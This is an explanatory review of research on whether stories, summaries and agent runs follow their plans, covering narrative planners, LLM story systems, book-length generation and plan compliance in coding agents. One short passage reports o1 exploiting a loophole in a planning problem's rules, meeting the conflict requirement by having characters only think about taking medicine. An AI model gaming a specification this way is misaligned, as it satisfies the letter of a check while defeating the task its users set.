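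IPOCL also requires the plan to achieve every goal a character takes up, so Olsen could never try to recover the ledger from Piet and be outwitted. *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability* (Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, 2026) describes two later planners that relax this rule. Glaive requires a character to have a plan that could work, but the plan doesn't have to succeed. Sabre also tracks what each character believes, including mistaken beliefs, and uses those beliefs in planning.

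### When a player breaks the plan

In a game, a player can break a causal link at any moment. Suppose the player controls a second knight in the *Aladdin* story. If this knight kills the dragon before Aladdin does, the planner can drop Aladdin's kill (action 2) and use the player's to support action 3. But suppose the knight also takes the lamp. Under this library's rules, nobody can take an object from a living person, and the program can't make the player hand it over. No new plan is certain to reach the ending, so the system has to interfere with the player's action, perhaps by making the lamp too hot to touch.

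Fisher, Siler and Ware, in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*, call replanning "accommodation" and changing the result of the player's action "intervention". A system can prepare both before the game begins. For every way the player could break a link, it works out a new plan from that point, then does the same for each new plan, which produces a branching tree of complete stories. Harris (2005), in *Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments*, added a way to change the plan before a clash would occur. In this example, the planner could send Aladdin up the mountain sooner. Other systems revise facts the player hasn't yet seen, such as which cave holds the lamp.

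Accommodation is close to an edit test that the plan always passes. When somebody changes one event, the program either changes the later events to fit or detects that it can't. Intervention keeps the author's ending by overruling the player. Fisher and colleagues warn that a player who sees the game break its own rules may stop relying on any of them.

A firm plot doesn't have to feel restrictive, though. Fisher and colleagues paired students anonymously, with one playing and the other running the story with powers like those of a planning system. They analysed 30 sessions and found a strong link between how well structured people thought the story was and how free they felt to influence it. A person who could improvise ran each story, so the result may not carry over to a program.

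### Can language models meet the same standard?

A planning problem has right and wrong answers, so a program can check a language model's plot without relying on a judge's opinion. In *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, Wang and Kreminski (2025) described three well-known problems from planning research to six models in plain English and checked the resulting plans with a logic solver.

In *Secret Agent*, the agent has to collect a gun and a key, get past guards and kill a mastermind. The plan only has to be causally sound. The plan for *Aladdin* must also include a motive for every deliberate action. In *Western*, a parent steals medicine for a child with a snakebite, while the shop owner tries to get it back and the sheriff tries to kill the parent. This plan must include a conflict, where one character's action would break a causal link that another character's plan depends on and at least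 one of the clashing actions fails.

| Model | *Secret Agent* (causal soundness) | *Aladdin* (motives) | *Western* (conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

Solution length doesn't explain the pattern. The shortest solution has six actions for *Western* and seven for *Secret Agent*, yet most models did far worse on *Western*. Causal errors were also easy to repair. GPT-4o's score on *Secret Agent* rose from 13 to 29 when the solver checked each action as the model proposed it and reported any mistake.

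Characters' motives were harder to plan. Wang and Kreminski made larger versions of *Aladdin* in which the king's order had to pass through other people, and adding one intermediary cut o1's success rate significantly. Most of its failed plans were causally sound, but characters acted without a valid reason. The model often gave them motives that nothing in the plan had established, even though the instructions warned against this. Wang and Kreminski suspect this happens because stories rarely spell out why people act, which leaves a model little to learn from. If they are right, the error would also be hard for an editor to spot, since readers are used to filling in motives themselves.

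These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably score much higher. But greater ability won't solve another problem, a flaw in the rules that appeared in the larger versions of *Western*, where characters had to travel to a shop for scarce medicine. The formal definition allowed two failed actions to conflict, and the solver didn't check whether a failed action had been possible. In some of its plans, o1 exploited this by having characters only think about taking the medicine, without going to the shop. A more capable model may be better at finding such gaps.

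The older method was also faster. Glaive solves the original *Aladdin* problem in 0.06 seconds and *Western* in about 28 seconds. A single attempt by o1 took roughly 100 seconds on *Aladdin* and 70 on *Western*, and often failed.

### Language models inside a planner

Combining a planner with a language model could keep the planner's guarantee and reduce the work, depending on which job the model does. The safest job is suggesting which events the planner should try first. The planner still checks every step, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce an unsound plot. Farrell and Ware, in *Planning Stories Neurally*, found that such guidance helped in most of their test problems. It is less clear that language models improve on the rules of thumb planners already use, since Senanayake and Ware (2025), in *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, found that the models were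 rarely more accurate.

Halberd, the planner that Senanayake and colleagues built, relies more on the language model. Sabre justifies each action by running a smaller search from the point of view of every character who takes it, and sometimes further searches for what that character thinks others will do. Halberd instead asks a language model which of the possible actions make sense for the characters. It still checks preconditions, so the plot remains causally sound, but the characters' motives depend on the model's answers. When the researchers checked those motives with Sabre's stricter method, they could justify 70% to 85% of them, depending on the model.

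Halberd's search was much smaller but slower. Sabre examined 7.4 million possible story states in three hours to produce 25 stories. Halberd examined only about 4,000 to 5,000, but took between 5 and 65 hours because it consulted the model each time. It also missed three to five of the 25 stories. Senanayake and colleagues point out that if the model rejects an essential action early, the planner may never reach the ending.

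They then asked 50 people to mark any action that didn't make sense. Readers marked 32% of the actions in Halberd's stories and 21% of those in Sabre's, even though Sabre had found a formal justification for every one of those actions. Both percentages are rough estimates, since readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. When a separate group of 50 chose which of two stories made more sense, they picked Sabre's 90 times and Halberd's 89 times.

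A language model can also write the action library, which is the most laborious part of planning. Kelly, Calderwood and colleagues (2023), in *There and Back Again*, had GPT-4 read short stories and turn each one into a planning problem for Glaive. If the first version failed, the program sent GPT-4 the error message or some advice and let it try once more. The second try raised the share of problems Glaive could read from 57% to 77%, and the share for which it found a complete plan from 21% to 34%. Kelly and colleagues intended the problems as drafts for an author to correct. The drafts were simple, with plans averaging about four actions, compared with eight for a set of problems that people had written.

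A successful plan could still be silly. In one story, a boy called Tom finds a pretty stone and surprises his friend Sue with it. In Glaive's version, Sue finds the stone, then Tom finds the same stone, plays with it, and gives it to her as a present. GPT-4 had written a rule that let characters find any object they didn't already have, even if someone else was holding it, and Glaive followed that rule correctly. Anyone who reads the plan can see the mistake, but fixing it requires knowing that the "find" action needs another precondition.

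In several other cases, GPT-4 wrote the author's goals so narrowly that they listed every event in the original story. Glaive could solve these problems, but they were of little use to an author because the library could hardly produce any other story.

### From a sound plot to a good story

Even a flawless library would guarantee only that the events are possible and, in planners like IPOCL, that some character has a reason for them. *The Story So Far on Narrative Planning*, a survey by Cardona-Rivera, Jhala and colleagues, uses a *Star Wars* comic to show how little this has to do with quality. Han Solo hides his ship in what he thinks is a cave but is actually the belly of a giant worm. This is a terrible way to keep the crew safe, but it makes for good suspense. Ordinary planners are designed to find short, efficient plans, so they would have no basis for choosing this one. Researchers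 have built planners for particular effects, such as suspense or irony, but they don't agree on which effects matter most. They can only learn from an audience whether a plan produces the intended effect.

The guarantee also covers only the plot. Most narrative planners leave out the discourse and what Cardona-Rivera and colleagues call the narration, the actual words or pictures. A person or another system has to write the prose, and the planner cannot check a paragraph against the plan's causal links. This is partly why later systems use language models to check the transitions between scenes.

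Kelly and colleagues examined this stage by having GPT-4 write stories from hand-made planning problems, with and without Glaive's plan. They assessed the stories through their own close reading, without outside readers. With the plan, the stories included all the necessary actions, and GPT-4 sometimes found sensible ways to join awkward ones. But it also introduced a sheriff who did nothing, and reduced a major event to "Indiana managed to defeat the Nazis". Without the plan, it sometimes missed the required ending. One set of goals required a space explorer's lizard friend to die. The lizard dies in a volcanic eruption in the story written with the plan, but in the one written without it, the pair go off to explore the universe together.

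## When neural networks write the prose, does editing the plan change the story?

A formal planner can only use actions that somebody has described by hand. From about 2018, researchers avoided this work by training neural networks on existing stories, and plans gradually changed from logic to ordinary text. Martin and colleagues (2018) reduced each sentence to an abstract event, then had one network predict the next event and another turn events back into sentences. Fan and colleagues (2018) generated a short premise and then a story from it. Plan-and-Write, by Yao and colleagues (2019), started from a title and produced a storyline, which *COMPASS* (2022) describes as an ordered list of words, then wrote a story from it. PlotMachines (2020) took an outline as input and tracked the state of the plot as it wrote.

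These plans no longer had preconditions, so a program could not check whether one event made a later one impossible.

The systems from before 2025 are outdated, and their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model writes. But Gu, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning Beyond Text* that most work on coherent long stories still uses their basic method of planning first and then writing in stages.

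### A storyline the network could ignore

Plan-and-Write learned its storylines from examples. A keyword program picked out phrases from thousands of five-sentence stories. One network learned to produce such phrases, and another learned to write a story from them.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Feng and Peng (2019), in *Plan, Write, and Revise*, tested what people could do with this kind of plan. They recruited 270 crowd workers, 30 for each version of the experiment, and gave them a fixed topic and five minutes to write. The workers rated their own stories from 1 to 5, and a separate group of readers rated them on the same scale.

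| What people could change | Would use it again (0 to 2) | Own rating of the story | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 2.34 |
| Choice of model and how varied its output was | 1.40 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| The storyline only | 1.27 | 3.36 | 3.21 |
| The sentences only | 1.60 | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| Both storyline and sentences | 1.55 | 3.55 | 3.54 |
| Alternate sentences, with no storyline | 1.52 | 3.38 | 3.55 |

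Editing the storyline raised readers' ratings by almost a full point over the program working alone. But the people who edited only the storyline were the least willing to use the system again, which quality ratings alone would not have revealed. Many complained that they couldn't guide it reliably. The most probable story usually contained all the storyline's phrases in order, but this wasn't guaranteed, and the network often left out uncommon phrases.

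This is a serious weakness, because people mostly need a plan for things the network wouldn't write without one. The program also replaced any word missing from its vocabulary with a broader or narrower one, so "sloop" could become "vessel" before it reached the network. The result fits Plan-and-Write's near-chance score in the persona test.

People who could edit sentences but not the storyline produced the best-rated stories. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that they benefited because they had only one thing to learn in five minutes. More practice might have helped people who edited the storyline, but it wouldn't have made the network follow their edits.

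### An outline in place of a memory

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words, far longer than those from earlier systems. The model first wrote a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline, then four passages for each point. For each passage, a new prompt contained the relevant characters, the earlier outline points, a summary of recent events, the current point and the full text of the last passage. The model generated several continuations, and two smaller networks helped choose the one that best fitted the previous passage and the current point.

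Readers judged 63.3% of these stories to have a coherent plot, compared with 46.7% when the researchers removed the plan. The share that stuck to the premise fell from 63.7% to 50.7%. But removing the plan also removed the specially built prompts. The system could handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, well under half of a story, so without those prompts it wrote the later passages with no information about how the story began. The plan was therefore partly serving as a memory, and since even small models can now take in 128,000 tokens, much of this gain may have disappeared.

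The step that chose between continuations mattered at least as much. Without it, the share of stories that stuck to the premise fell from 63.3% to 42.7% in a separate comparison. Even with this step, some stories departed from their outlines. In one example, the outline begins with Shannon travelling to the nineteenth century, where she meets Jaxon. The story begins with her hurrying to meet her friend Hannah, introduces Jaxon as the man who proposed to Hannah, and returns to the outline only later. Yang and colleagues thought people could easily control such a system, since most of it works in plain language, but they didn't test this.

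### How DOC holds a passage to its outline

The same four researchers built DOC (Detailed Outline Control) later that year to deal with skipped outline points. It makes the outline much more specific and then pushes the writing model towards each item as it writes. As *DOC* explains, the program prepares and drafts a story in four stages:

1. From a premise of 30 to 60 words, GPT-3 writes a setting, up to ten characters and a short outline.
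2. The program splits each outline item into smaller events, then splits those again. GPT-3 proposes ten candidates for each new event after seeing the items above and around it. The program discards repetitive or badly formed candidates. It chooses the first event under each heading for its similarity to the heading, and the others with a network that detects events in the wrong order.
3. It adds a location and a list of characters to each event. It also updates the character descriptions, so that a woman who falls ill in one event is still ill in the next.
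4. It drafts the story one event at a time, in chunks of 64 tokens. The prompt includes the current event and the next one, so that the passage can lead into what follows. The program moves on when the passage scores well enough for relevance and coherence, or after eight chunks.

During the fourth stage, a second network called the controller influences every word. It has one five-hundredth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the model that writes the prose. The researchers trained it on story passages paired with summaries, some of which belonged to other passages from the same story. They also made passages that began on topic and then switched to another part of the story, to teach the controller to detect when a text drifts from its summary.

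The controller considers the writing model's 100 most likely next tokens and gives each token *t* a new score:

score(*t*) = log *p*(*t*) + λ log *q*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the writing model's probability for token *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the controller's estimate of the probability that the passage will match the outline item if *t* comes next. λ sets the strength of control. It is 0 for the first chunk, rises by 3 with each further chunk up to a maximum of 10, and returns to 0 for the next item. Control therefore gets stronger, up to that maximum, the longer a passage goes on without matching its item.

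Suppose an editor changes chapter 3 of the ferry story so that a fire destroys the ferry. The writing model gives "rain" a probability of 0.20 as the next word and "smoke" 0.05. The controller estimates the chance that the text will match the plan as 0.3 after "rain" and 0.6 after "smoke". In the first chunk, λ is 0, so "rain" remains four times as likely as "smoke". In the second chunk, λ is 3, so the scores are 0.20 × 0.3³ = 0.0054 for "rain" and 0.05 × 0.6³ = 0.0108 for "smoke", which makes "smoke" twice as likely.

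The controller makes words that fit the plan more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that any planned event will happen. It also needs access to the model's probabilities at every token. This was impractical through GPT-3's public interface, so DOC used an open model, OPT-175B, to write the prose. DOC took two to three times as long as Re3 to write a story.

### More control, but not always a better story

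DOC beat Re3 on plot, relevance to the outline and interest when readers compared passages from 20 stories. To find out which part was responsible, the researchers removed the detailed outline and the controller in turn and compared passages from ten stories. The figures are the percentages of passages that readers judged to have each quality.

| Comparison | Coherent plot | Follows the main outline | Interesting |
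|---|---|---|---|
| Full DOC | 73.5 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Without the detailed outline | 61.8 | 41.2 | 57.8 |
| Full DOC | 70.6 | 73.5 | 50.0 |
| Without the controller | 62.7 | 52.0 | 58.8 |

The controller kept passages closer to the outline, and only these differences were statistically significant. There was no sign that it made the passages more interesting, and it may have made them slightly less so. When the researchers increased its strength further, the prose became narrow and repetitive. An author may accept duller writing to get a particular event, but may prefer to leave the controller off if they only want a good story.

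The controller had more trouble with small details. With it, a reader found 58.5% of the lowest-level events in their own passage or a neighbouring one, compared with 37.8% without it. Some of the missing events were too vague to recognise or made little sense where the outline put them. Even so, a person who edited one of these low-level events couldn't count on seeing the change in the story.

*DOC* also reports a test in which 20 people edited the outlines. Each person wrote a premise and spent up to five minutes editing a short outline. For Re3, they then had ten more minutes to edit that outline. For DOC, the system expanded the outline twice, and they had five minutes to edit it after each expansion. Both systems then wrote stories from the edited outlines.

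When asked which system gave them more control, 80% of participants chose DOC and 5% chose Re3. DOC also followed their intentions better in 80% of passages, compared with 17.3% for Re3, and 75% of participants would choose DOC if they cared most about quality. The cause of this preference is uncertain because DOC gave people both a more detailed outline to edit and a controller to enforce it. In written comments, several people credited the outline, including one who praised "the level of detail I was able to control".

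Three of them found Re3's story more exciting or more enjoyable to read but still said DOC's was closer to what they had planned. One of the others felt they had little control over either system, and another found that their invented country, Liberius, had turned into Liberia. This also didn't test editing, since nobody changed one item in the plan and had the story written again.

### What professional writers made of it

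*Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2022) describes two-hour sessions in which 15 theatre and film professionals used a system called Dramatron. The writer supplies a log line, a sentence or two that sums up the central conflict. Dramatron uses it to produce a title and characters, then a list of scenes, then descriptions of the locations, and finally the dialogue. At each step, the writer can edit the text, ask for another version or have the model continue. They can also go back and change an earlier step.

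All but two participants liked this arrangement. One said that a writer could "do as much human-ing as you want at any level". The two exceptions preferred not to work in a fixed order. Another participant would rather have started with a character and an obstacle than with a log line.

The most useful complaint was about the dialogue. Dramatron wrote each scene from the list of scenes, without the earlier dialogue in its prompt, so a playwright could approve a consistent list and still get characters who contradicted what they had said a scene earlier. The contradictions were in details the model invented while writing, like Marta's broken wrist in the ferry story, so editing the scene list would not have revealed them. Partway through the study, Mirowski and colleagues added the previous scene's summary to the prompt, but not its dialogue.

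These sessions are good evidence of what experienced writers value in a plan, but weaker evidence of how much control it gives them, because the researchers didn't compare Dramatron with another system and kept improving it between sessions.

### Seeing what an outline allows

*WhatELSE* (Lu, Zhou and Wang, 2025) presents a planning tool for text games in which a player's choices change the story. An outline for such a game has to fit many possible plots, and "a small creature got into an accident" fits far more of them than "the ant fell into water." The game's author can make the whole outline or a single phrase more abstract or more concrete. The tool then simulates several kinds of player and shows the resulting stories.

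Lu and colleagues illustrate this with an author whose game should teach that kindness is never wasted. She changes "the hunter" to "a character" so that the plot can vary more, then finds that the moral has disappeared from several sample stories. She settles on "a human character with power".

Twelve people, nine of whom had never made an interactive story, tested WhatELSE. They also used a chat assistant that, like WhatELSE, could produce an outline for them to edit. Half started with WhatELSE and half with the chat assistant. They spent 15 minutes on each outline and then played the resulting game.

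| Median rating | WhatELSE | Chat assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the outline | 7 | 5 | 0.048 |
| Satisfaction with the outline | 7 | 6 | 0.047 |
| Game's fit with the moral | 6 | 4 | 0.020 |
| Satisfaction with the game's events | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.014 |

With only 12 people and 20 questions, p-values just below 0.05 are weak evidence. The study also compared two ways of editing an outline, so it can't show whether having an outline is better than having none. The differences in the games are a little stronger, but they partly reflect that WhatELSE keeps a record of the game world and checks events against it. In the chat assistant's game, one player killed a character who came back several rounds later.

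Several participants were surprised by the sample stories, which suggests they had misjudged what their outlines allowed. An author who reads only the outline could make the same mistake, so generating a few sample texts before approving a plan is an easy precaution. It would work for novels and reports as well as games.

### Removing a name from the plan

Summaries allow a more precise test than stories, because a program can check many of their details against the source document. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write a small explicit plan, an ordered list of names, dates and numbers, before writing a summary that used them. A program then deleted every item on the list that didn't appear in the source article, and the model wrote the summary again from the shorter list. The model chose its words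 by a fixed search without randomness, so any change in the summary came from the edit.

In one example, the model planned "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" and wrote that the football club Walsall had signed Falkirk's defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. The article didn't contain "Liam" or "two", so the program deleted both from the plan. In the new summary, Walsall signed "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer".

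Both items disappeared, as they should have. But the model added a free transfer, which the plan couldn't prevent because it listed only names, dates and numbers. The edit also removed a correct detail, the contract's two-year length, which appears in the human-written summary.

Narayan and colleagues ran the test on about 11,300 single-sentence summaries, which they divided into two groups by whether the article contained every name, date and number in the human-written summary. For 50 articles from each group, people rated the model's summaries from 1 to 5 on how faithful they were to the article.

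| | First group, before the edit | After | Second group, before the edit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of names, dates and numbers found in the article | 75.1% | 94.3% | 35.7% | 74.6% |
| Faithfulness, as rated by people | 4.13 | 4.09 | 3.31 | 3.53 |

The edit had a large effect on what it targeted but no statistically significant effect on people's ratings. In the first group, the average rating fell slightly. A summary can use only names from the article and still get the events wrong.

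In another edit, the researchers replaced the list in the model's plan with the one from the human-written summary, and the model followed it closely. The match between the names, dates and numbers in the model's summary and those in the human-written one rose from 55% to 99%. That is far better than DOC's result with small events, but these plans had about three items and the text was one sentence long.

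Following the plan this closely can produce errors when the plan is bad. Starting with an article about the former head of BP, the researchers changed the list to "Brent Crude, Unions", and the model wrote about "the former chief executive of the Unions". The system in *Writing Like the Best* (Liu and Chang, 2025) can skip parts of a plan. It turns a text about one district into a list of questions, replaces the district's name with another, and answers the questions to write a new text. Some questions don't suit the new district, so the model rates its confidence in each answer and leaves out low-confidence answers.

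### When the text follows a plan that is wrong

In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), Grenander, Varia and colleagues found that the benefits of planning largely disappeared on longer, more complicated texts. They trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, to summarize short stories and television scripts of about 7,600 tokens. Some versions first wrote a numbered list of events. Others first wrote questions and answers about story details, a method from later work by Narayan's group, or combined the two.

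Two of the researchers then read five of the stories and checked the summaries by hand.

| How the model wrote the summary | Plan points that appear in it | Claims the story supports | Main events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a plan | – | 75.3% | 46.8% |
| From its own list of events | 91.7% | 74.1% | 43.2% |
| From its own events, questions and answers | 97.8% | 71.3% | 37.7% |
| Without seeing the list of events it writes separately | 71.9% | 74.2% | 57.0% |
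| From a list of events by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 84.6% | 74.2% |

The summaries followed their plans closely but were no more accurate than ordinary summaries, because the plans contained just as many errors. A reviewer who compared a summary only with its plan would have found almost nothing wrong. Long plans also sometimes left the model too little room to finish the summary, which helps explain the poor coverage.

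The summaries in the fourth row contained 72% of the points in a plan that the model had not seen while writing them. The same model, reading the same story, tends to pick out the same events. Much of the 92% adherence in the second row might therefore have occurred without the plan.

Swapping in Claude's plans is closer to an edit test, and here the summaries did change, covering many more of the main events and making fewer unsupported claims. However, Claude had prepared its plans from summaries written by people, so the small model had help that wouldn't be available for a new story. Even then, it tended to follow the plan for a while and then add things that never happened. With only five stories, the exact percentages could easily change, but it is plausible that a model that follows its plan also repeats the plan's mistakes.

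This makes it worth checking the plan before writing any prose. PLOTTER, a system built by Gu and colleagues, plans a script as a network of events joined by links such as cause and suspense. Critic models look for weak motives or gaps in the plot and propose changes. An ordinary program then rejects any change that would make an event cause itself, or leave an event with no path from the story's beginning or no path to its end.

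GPT-4.1 judged PLOTTER's scripts better than those from updated versions of DOC and Dramatron. It compared the scripts' quality, so the results don't show whether a person who edited the network would get the script they wanted. The fixed rules are also much weaker than the causal links in a formal plan. They would accept the edit that hides Marta's ledger aboard the ferry, because all four chapters would still form an unbroken path from beginning to end.

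## Does the finished text follow its plan?

Correcting a plan before the writing starts helps only if the text then follows the plan. Adherence was high in the short summaries that Grenander and colleagues studied, but lower for the small events in DOC's longer stories. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) measured adherence over whole books, using a model they had trained to write a plan and expand it into a novel.

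### How the model learned to expand a plan

Published novels don't come with their plans, so Zierstek and colleagues worked backwards from about 6,000 public-domain books. They had language models summarize each book in layers:

1. A model divided each chapter into scenes and listed the events of each scene in short bullet points. It also scored the scene from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, such as action, dialogue and pacing.
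2. It combined the scene summaries into a chapter summary, with notes on the characters and the writing style.
3. It combined the chapters into a plan of the whole book, which covered the story arcs, the characters, the rules of the story's world and about 35 features of the prose.
4. It used this material to write a preview, much like the blurb on a back cover, and a request that a user might have typed to get the book.

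Training reversed the order, teaching a model with 14 billion parameters to start from the request and produce the preview, the book plan, the chapter plans and finally the original author's prose. When the trained model writes a new book, it plans and writes chapter 1, then writes a plan, a scene breakdown and the prose for each later chapter in turn. A separate program enforces the order of these parts but doesn't influence their content.

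The plans made up 39% of the training text, or about 42,000 tokens of plan for an average book of 65,000 tokens. Reviewing a whole plan would mean reading roughly 30,000 words, the length of a short novel.

### Where the plan gets lost

Zierstek and colleagues tested the model on 360 new requests. Two-thirds were for original fiction and the rest for fan fiction, which borrows characters and settings from existing works. They scored each stage from 1 to 7 on how well it carried over the one before it, then converted the scores to percentages. The table gives both.

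| Step | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Request to preview | 93.7% (6.6 out of 7) | 86.0% (6.2) |
| Preview to book plan | 54.2% (4.3) | 28.1% (2.7) |
| Book plan to first chapter | 39.2% (3.4) | 31.1% (2.9) |

The conversion sets a score of 1 to 0% and a score of 7 to 100%, so 39.2% means an average score of 1 + 6 × 0.392 = 3.35, a little below the middle of the scale. It does not mean that the chapter contained 39% of the items in the plan, and multiplying the percentages in a column does not show how much of a request survives. Zierstek and colleagues don't explain what each point on the scale means or who gave the scores, so the differences between stages are more informative than any single figure.

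The preview keeps most of the request, which is fairly easy for a text of about a hundred words. Much more is lost when the model expands the preview into a book plan. For fan fiction, the greatest loss occurs at this step, before the model writes any prose. Zierstek and colleagues suggest that fan fiction requires detailed knowledge of particular characters and events, which their model only partly has.

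The scores for the first chapter may be unfairly low, because a book plan covers the whole story and an opening chapter should carry out only a small part of it. A perfect first chapter of the ferry story would contain neither the storm nor the resignation. When Zierstek and colleagues compared first chapters with the plans for those chapters, the average was 73.1%, about twice the combined score of 36.5% against the book plan. Some of that gap probably comes from comparing one chapter with a whole book's plan. The rest would come from details lost between the book plan and the chapter plan, a step they didn't score separately.

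### Adherence falls as the book goes on

Chapter 2 scored 65.4% against its own plan. Scores for later chapters fell unevenly, with a low of 37.2% and 50.8% for the last chapter evaluated. Zierstek and colleagues attribute part of the first drop to the model deriving the plan for chapter 1 directly from the book plan but producing the other chapter plans after it has written some of the story. They consider the overall scores too low for reliable book-length writing.

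In very long runs, the model also got stuck repeating the same words or sentences and never recovered. If the averages include chapters with this repetition, some of the decline comes from a general breakdown in the writing.

The system writes chapter 1 early so that a user can abandon a poor book before paying for the rest. That chapter is useful for judging the prose but misleading about how well the book follows its plan, because every later chapter follows its plan less closely. A reviewer who can check only a few chapters should include some from near the end.

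An average score can also hide a pattern that matters to an editor. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,541 software changes that coding agents made in projects with standing written instructions. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and never followed others. If book-writing models behave similarly, an editor could learn which kinds of edit work and rely on those. A model that dropped half of the plan's items at random could have the same average but would be much harder to steer. Separate scores for each kind of plan item, such as events, settings and motives, would help an editor tell the two cases apart.

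### Attention to the plan is not adherence

Zierstek and colleagues also checked whether the model was still using the plan by measuring its attention. When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much information it takes from that token. In typical runs, about half of the attention went to material outside the current chapter. In one first chapter, attention to the list of world rules rose sharply where the prose described alliances and rivalries between factions, which is the kind of information the list contains. Zierstek and colleagues conclude that the model continued to use the plan after writing it.

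This is good evidence that the model can still draw on the plan, but it doesn't show that the text follows the plan. While writing chapter 3 of the ferry story, a model could attend to the plan for Marta's name and the ferry, but contradict it by having the ferry arrive safely. In later chapters, the material outside the current chapter also includes the earlier prose, so we can infer even less about the plan from the total.

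In the study's own results, attention to the plan didn't always mean the text followed it. The model kept attending to the plan in later chapters, even though adherence was lower there. In one failed run, the text repeated itself while attention alternated between the current chapter and earlier material, including the plan. An edit test would be more informative, but Zierstek and colleagues don't report one.

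The model wrote good openings even though it didn't follow its plans closely. It beat GPT-5.5 on all seven automated tests of first chapters and Claude Opus 4.8 on four, although other models beat it on four of the seven. For example, it kept an important question open in 32% of its first chapters, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who only wants an engaging first chapter may not mind that it differs from the plan.

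### How coding agents treat a plan

Studies of agents make controlled changes to a plan, which the book study does not, but the task is fixing software bugs rather than writing. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, such as opening a file or running a program, and sees the result of each one. Its plan lists kinds of work rather than the events a story outline would list. The agent also gets feedback from the software, and tests show whether the repair succeeded.

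In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: explore the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives. One had no plan, two left out a phase, two added work, one changed the order, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

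They combined three measures into a compliance score:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity falls below 1 when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan.

In one example run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug in steps 1 to 4, explored the code in steps 5 to 7, patched it at step 8 and began validating at step 10. All four planned phases occurred, so coverage is 1. The plan put exploring the code before reproducing the bug, but the agent did these in reverse. At most three of the four phases are therefore in the planned order, so order is 3/4. The agent did no unplanned kinds of work, so fidelity is 1. The score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91, even though the patch didn't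 fix the bug.

Another run explored the code, patched it and stopped, skipping half the plan. Coverage and order were both 0.5, but the score was 0.63 because the formula takes a cube root, which makes low compliance look better than it is.

The formula also doesn't measure how well the agent does each phase, so a useless test counts as much as a good one. A similar formula for the ferry story could show that a ledger, a storm and a town meeting appear in the right order, but not who has the ledger at the end.

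### What happened when the plan changed

Agents without a plan still followed much of the standard plan, presumably because they had learned similar routines in training. So, as with Grenander's summaries, high compliance doesn't show that the plan caused the agents' behavior.

Even so, removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. The rate fell most for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least. A plan can apparently improve the work even when the agent doesn't follow it closely, perhaps by keeping the agent from stopping too early.

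Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan could be worse than no plan. When the plan left out the phase for reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small skipped that phase more often than they did with no plan, and they fixed fewer bugs. The models seem to have treated the missing phase as unnecessary. Someone who shortens a plan to make it easier to review could cause the same problem.

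The size of the harm is less certain. With the same phase missing, DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formed commands in 349 of its 497 runs. It did so in 413 runs when the researchers only asked for a summary of the changes at the end, which should have been harmless. This model seems to have been sensitive to any change in its instructions, so its results are weak evidence about the quality of the plans. GPT-5 mini's results are better evidence. It did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught and corrected.

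Reminders helped more consistently. As a run gets longer, file contents and error messages build up in the context and can draw the model's attention away from the original plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. But the compliance score rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may have helped mainly by bringing agents back from irrelevant work. Story systems such as Re3 and DOC already use a similar method, putting the current outline item into the prompt for each passage. Reminders alone may not be enough for a novel, because Zierstek's model has each chapter's plan nearby in its context when it writes that chapter, and its adherence still declines.

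### Plans as advice and plans that a program enforces

The agents in these experiments were free to depart from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared plans given as advice with plans that a program enforces. In the advisory version, a model wrote a plan and passed it to an agent that chose one action at a time. In the enforced version, a program controlled the order of work in one of four ways:

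- A predefined plan stays fixed from beginning to end.
- A sequential plan can change after each step, in light of the result.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into smaller goals and sends each one to a separate worker.
- A search tries several plans from the same starting point, and a model judge picks the best result.

An advisory run counted as following its plan only if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, though it could do other things in between. The study's summary gives rates of 22% to 45% across three sets of tasks, but the detailed results for those sets range from 12.1% to 44.6%. The lowest rate came from one model's runs on software bugs. Rates on a fourth set, made up of website tasks, ranged from 42.2% to 67.9%. The full range is therefore about 12% to 68%, which is wider than the summary shows.

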